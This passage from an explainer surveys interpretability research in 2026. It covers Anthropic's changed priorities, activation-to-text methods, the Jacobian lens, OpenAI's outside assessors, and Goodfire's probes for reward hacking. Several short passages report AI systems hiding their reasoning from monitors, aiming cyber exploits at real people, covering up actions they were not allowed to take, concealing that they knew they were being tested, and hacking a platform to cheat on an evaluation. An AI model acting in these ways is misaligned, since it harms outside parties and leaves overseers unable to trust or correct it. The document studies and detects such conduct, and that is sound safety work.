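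### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's team had long shared Gao's goal of decomposing models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, much shorter than the 5 to 10 years Amodei had given for a reliable "MRI" of a model. It also studies models' cognition at different levels of abstraction, so it doesn't have to build every explanation up from the smallest parts.

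Lindsey worries that reading a model's output and written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. DeepMind's investigation of Gemini was easy because the model wrote down what it was confused about. If models stop doing this, even researchers who always try the simplest method first will have to examine activations more often.

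Another reason is that AI systems have caused real incidents. Claude and other models have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context led to the decision. Lindsey's team has worked extensively on these investigations.

The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect the alignment of future models, and it lists the basic science of cognition and generalisation among its current work. This is close to the theory of learning that Simon and colleagues hope for, though Lindsey's team is approaching it through experiments. Not everyone at Anthropic had given up on dictionaries. In June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson were working on a new kind of sparse autoencoder in the company's fellowship programme.

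One of the team's new tools turns activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. When they used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

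### Reading a model's middle layers

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, also puts activations into words, but without training a model to write the descriptions. It is meant to reveal concepts that a model uses but does not output, such as Texas in the prompt about Dallas. A model's final step scores every possible next token, and the lens extends that step to the middle layers.

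To do so, researchers measure how a small change to the activations in one layer affects the activations in the last layer. They average this over many positions and prompts, as Elie, in *J-space, open models*, a largely AI-written explainer, describes. The averages form a table of numbers, J, and "Jacobian" is the mathematical name for a table of such sensitivities. If h is an activation from the middle layer and U is the model's usual conversion from its last layer to token scores, the lens computes

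scores = U J h

Suppose h contains only two values, 2 and 1. On average, a small increase in the first value raises the score for "Texas" by three times that increase, and a small increase in the second lowers the score by the size of the increase. The reading for "Texas" is then 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. If few other tokens score as high, the researchers have a reason to think that the model is representing Texas at that point.

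The simple average can be misleading because the measurements at some positions are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts the activations in each layer into clusters and computes a separate J for each. It then combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

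Researchers can use the lens without defining a feature or training a dictionary, but they still assume that one linear map per layer is good enough for reading the model's representations. They can name a concept only with tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a plan that takes a paragraph to describe might show up as a few loosely related words, or not at all. An activation's average influence may also be a poor predictor of its influence on one prompt. An investigator who sees "test" near the top of the list should therefore change the activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

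### Goodfire goes inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, where Nick Cammarata wrote his essay on neurons. The arrangement includes a secure workspace at OpenAI and rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

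Such assessors are likely to care about reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating, and Goodfire had just published research on it. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. The company built probes that detect the signal while a model is working. Goodfire cites an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Researchers can build a probe like this from examples of cheating without knowing the circuit behind the cheating.

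Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Goodfire's independence is also in question. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, and a possible acquisition gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while assessing it.

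### Do proxy tasks starve basic science?

Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability against Segerie, objected to the reasoning in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In the comments, he argued again that people can almost never say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, this time using Newton as his example. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, so people should usually prefer them if they can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

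*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different objection, that metrics may crowd out understanding even if researchers value both. Working with a model's internals adds difficulties that black-box methods avoid. If researchers must still beat those methods on a practical task, the projects that survive will be those that did well on the task, whether or not they helped anyone understand a model. The essay's example is Anthropic's method for putting activations into words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had.

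Nanda's team concedes that research driven purely by curiosity may lead to breakthroughs that its own approach would miss, and its members disagree about how much of this research the field needs. But they expect researchers to do too much of it because it is enjoyable. They compromise by exploring freely for a limited time, often two weeks, and then using the findings to do something measurable. Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is enough. If researchers find no such use, they may extend the deadline once. Lindsey told the team he prefers to explore more freely and use objective tasks mainly to check the results at the end.

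Nanda's weekend with Othello-GPT would have passed easily, because it soon led to a prediction that a probe could test. Cammarata's work is harder to fit into two-week blocks, because he studied neurons and circuits for many months before he published his case against superposition. Practical tasks might not have exposed the mistake either. Neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, so comparing the two wouldn't have shown whether a network had stored its representation of a car across neurons that detect dogs.

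Sparse autoencoders are the best evidence for the reply that basic science drifts without feedback, although the researchers who worked on them did have some. They could measure how well a dictionary rebuilt the activations, but they drifted because nobody knew how that number related to understanding a model. Proxy tasks can have the same fault, as with the lie detector that detects only confessions, so insisting on a measurable result isn't enough.

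Gao's programme also gets some feedback, because other people can measure how small a circuit is and test whether it is faithful. Someone has already challenged his team's circuits on that basis. Nanda and his co-authors would welcome a complicated method from ambitious researchers if it verifiably worked on an important task. They disagree with Gao mainly about how long to keep going without such a result, and they expect very powerful AI soon enough to make a long wait risky.

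A commenter on the DeepMind post quoted Kuhn's remark that a paradigm wins support by solving problems that researchers see as acute. On this view, proxy tasks could help the field find the theory it lacks. Work on evaluation awareness hasn't led to one so far. Steering exposed a serious problem with Anthropic's tests, but researchers still can't be sure what the vector they subtracted represents.

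Nanda's team argued that one more researcher would do more good in pragmatic work, because most people in the field seemed to prefer basic science. It did not argue that everyone should switch. Its argument was a judgement about the field in 2025, and it becomes less persuasive each time another large team switches to pragmatic work.
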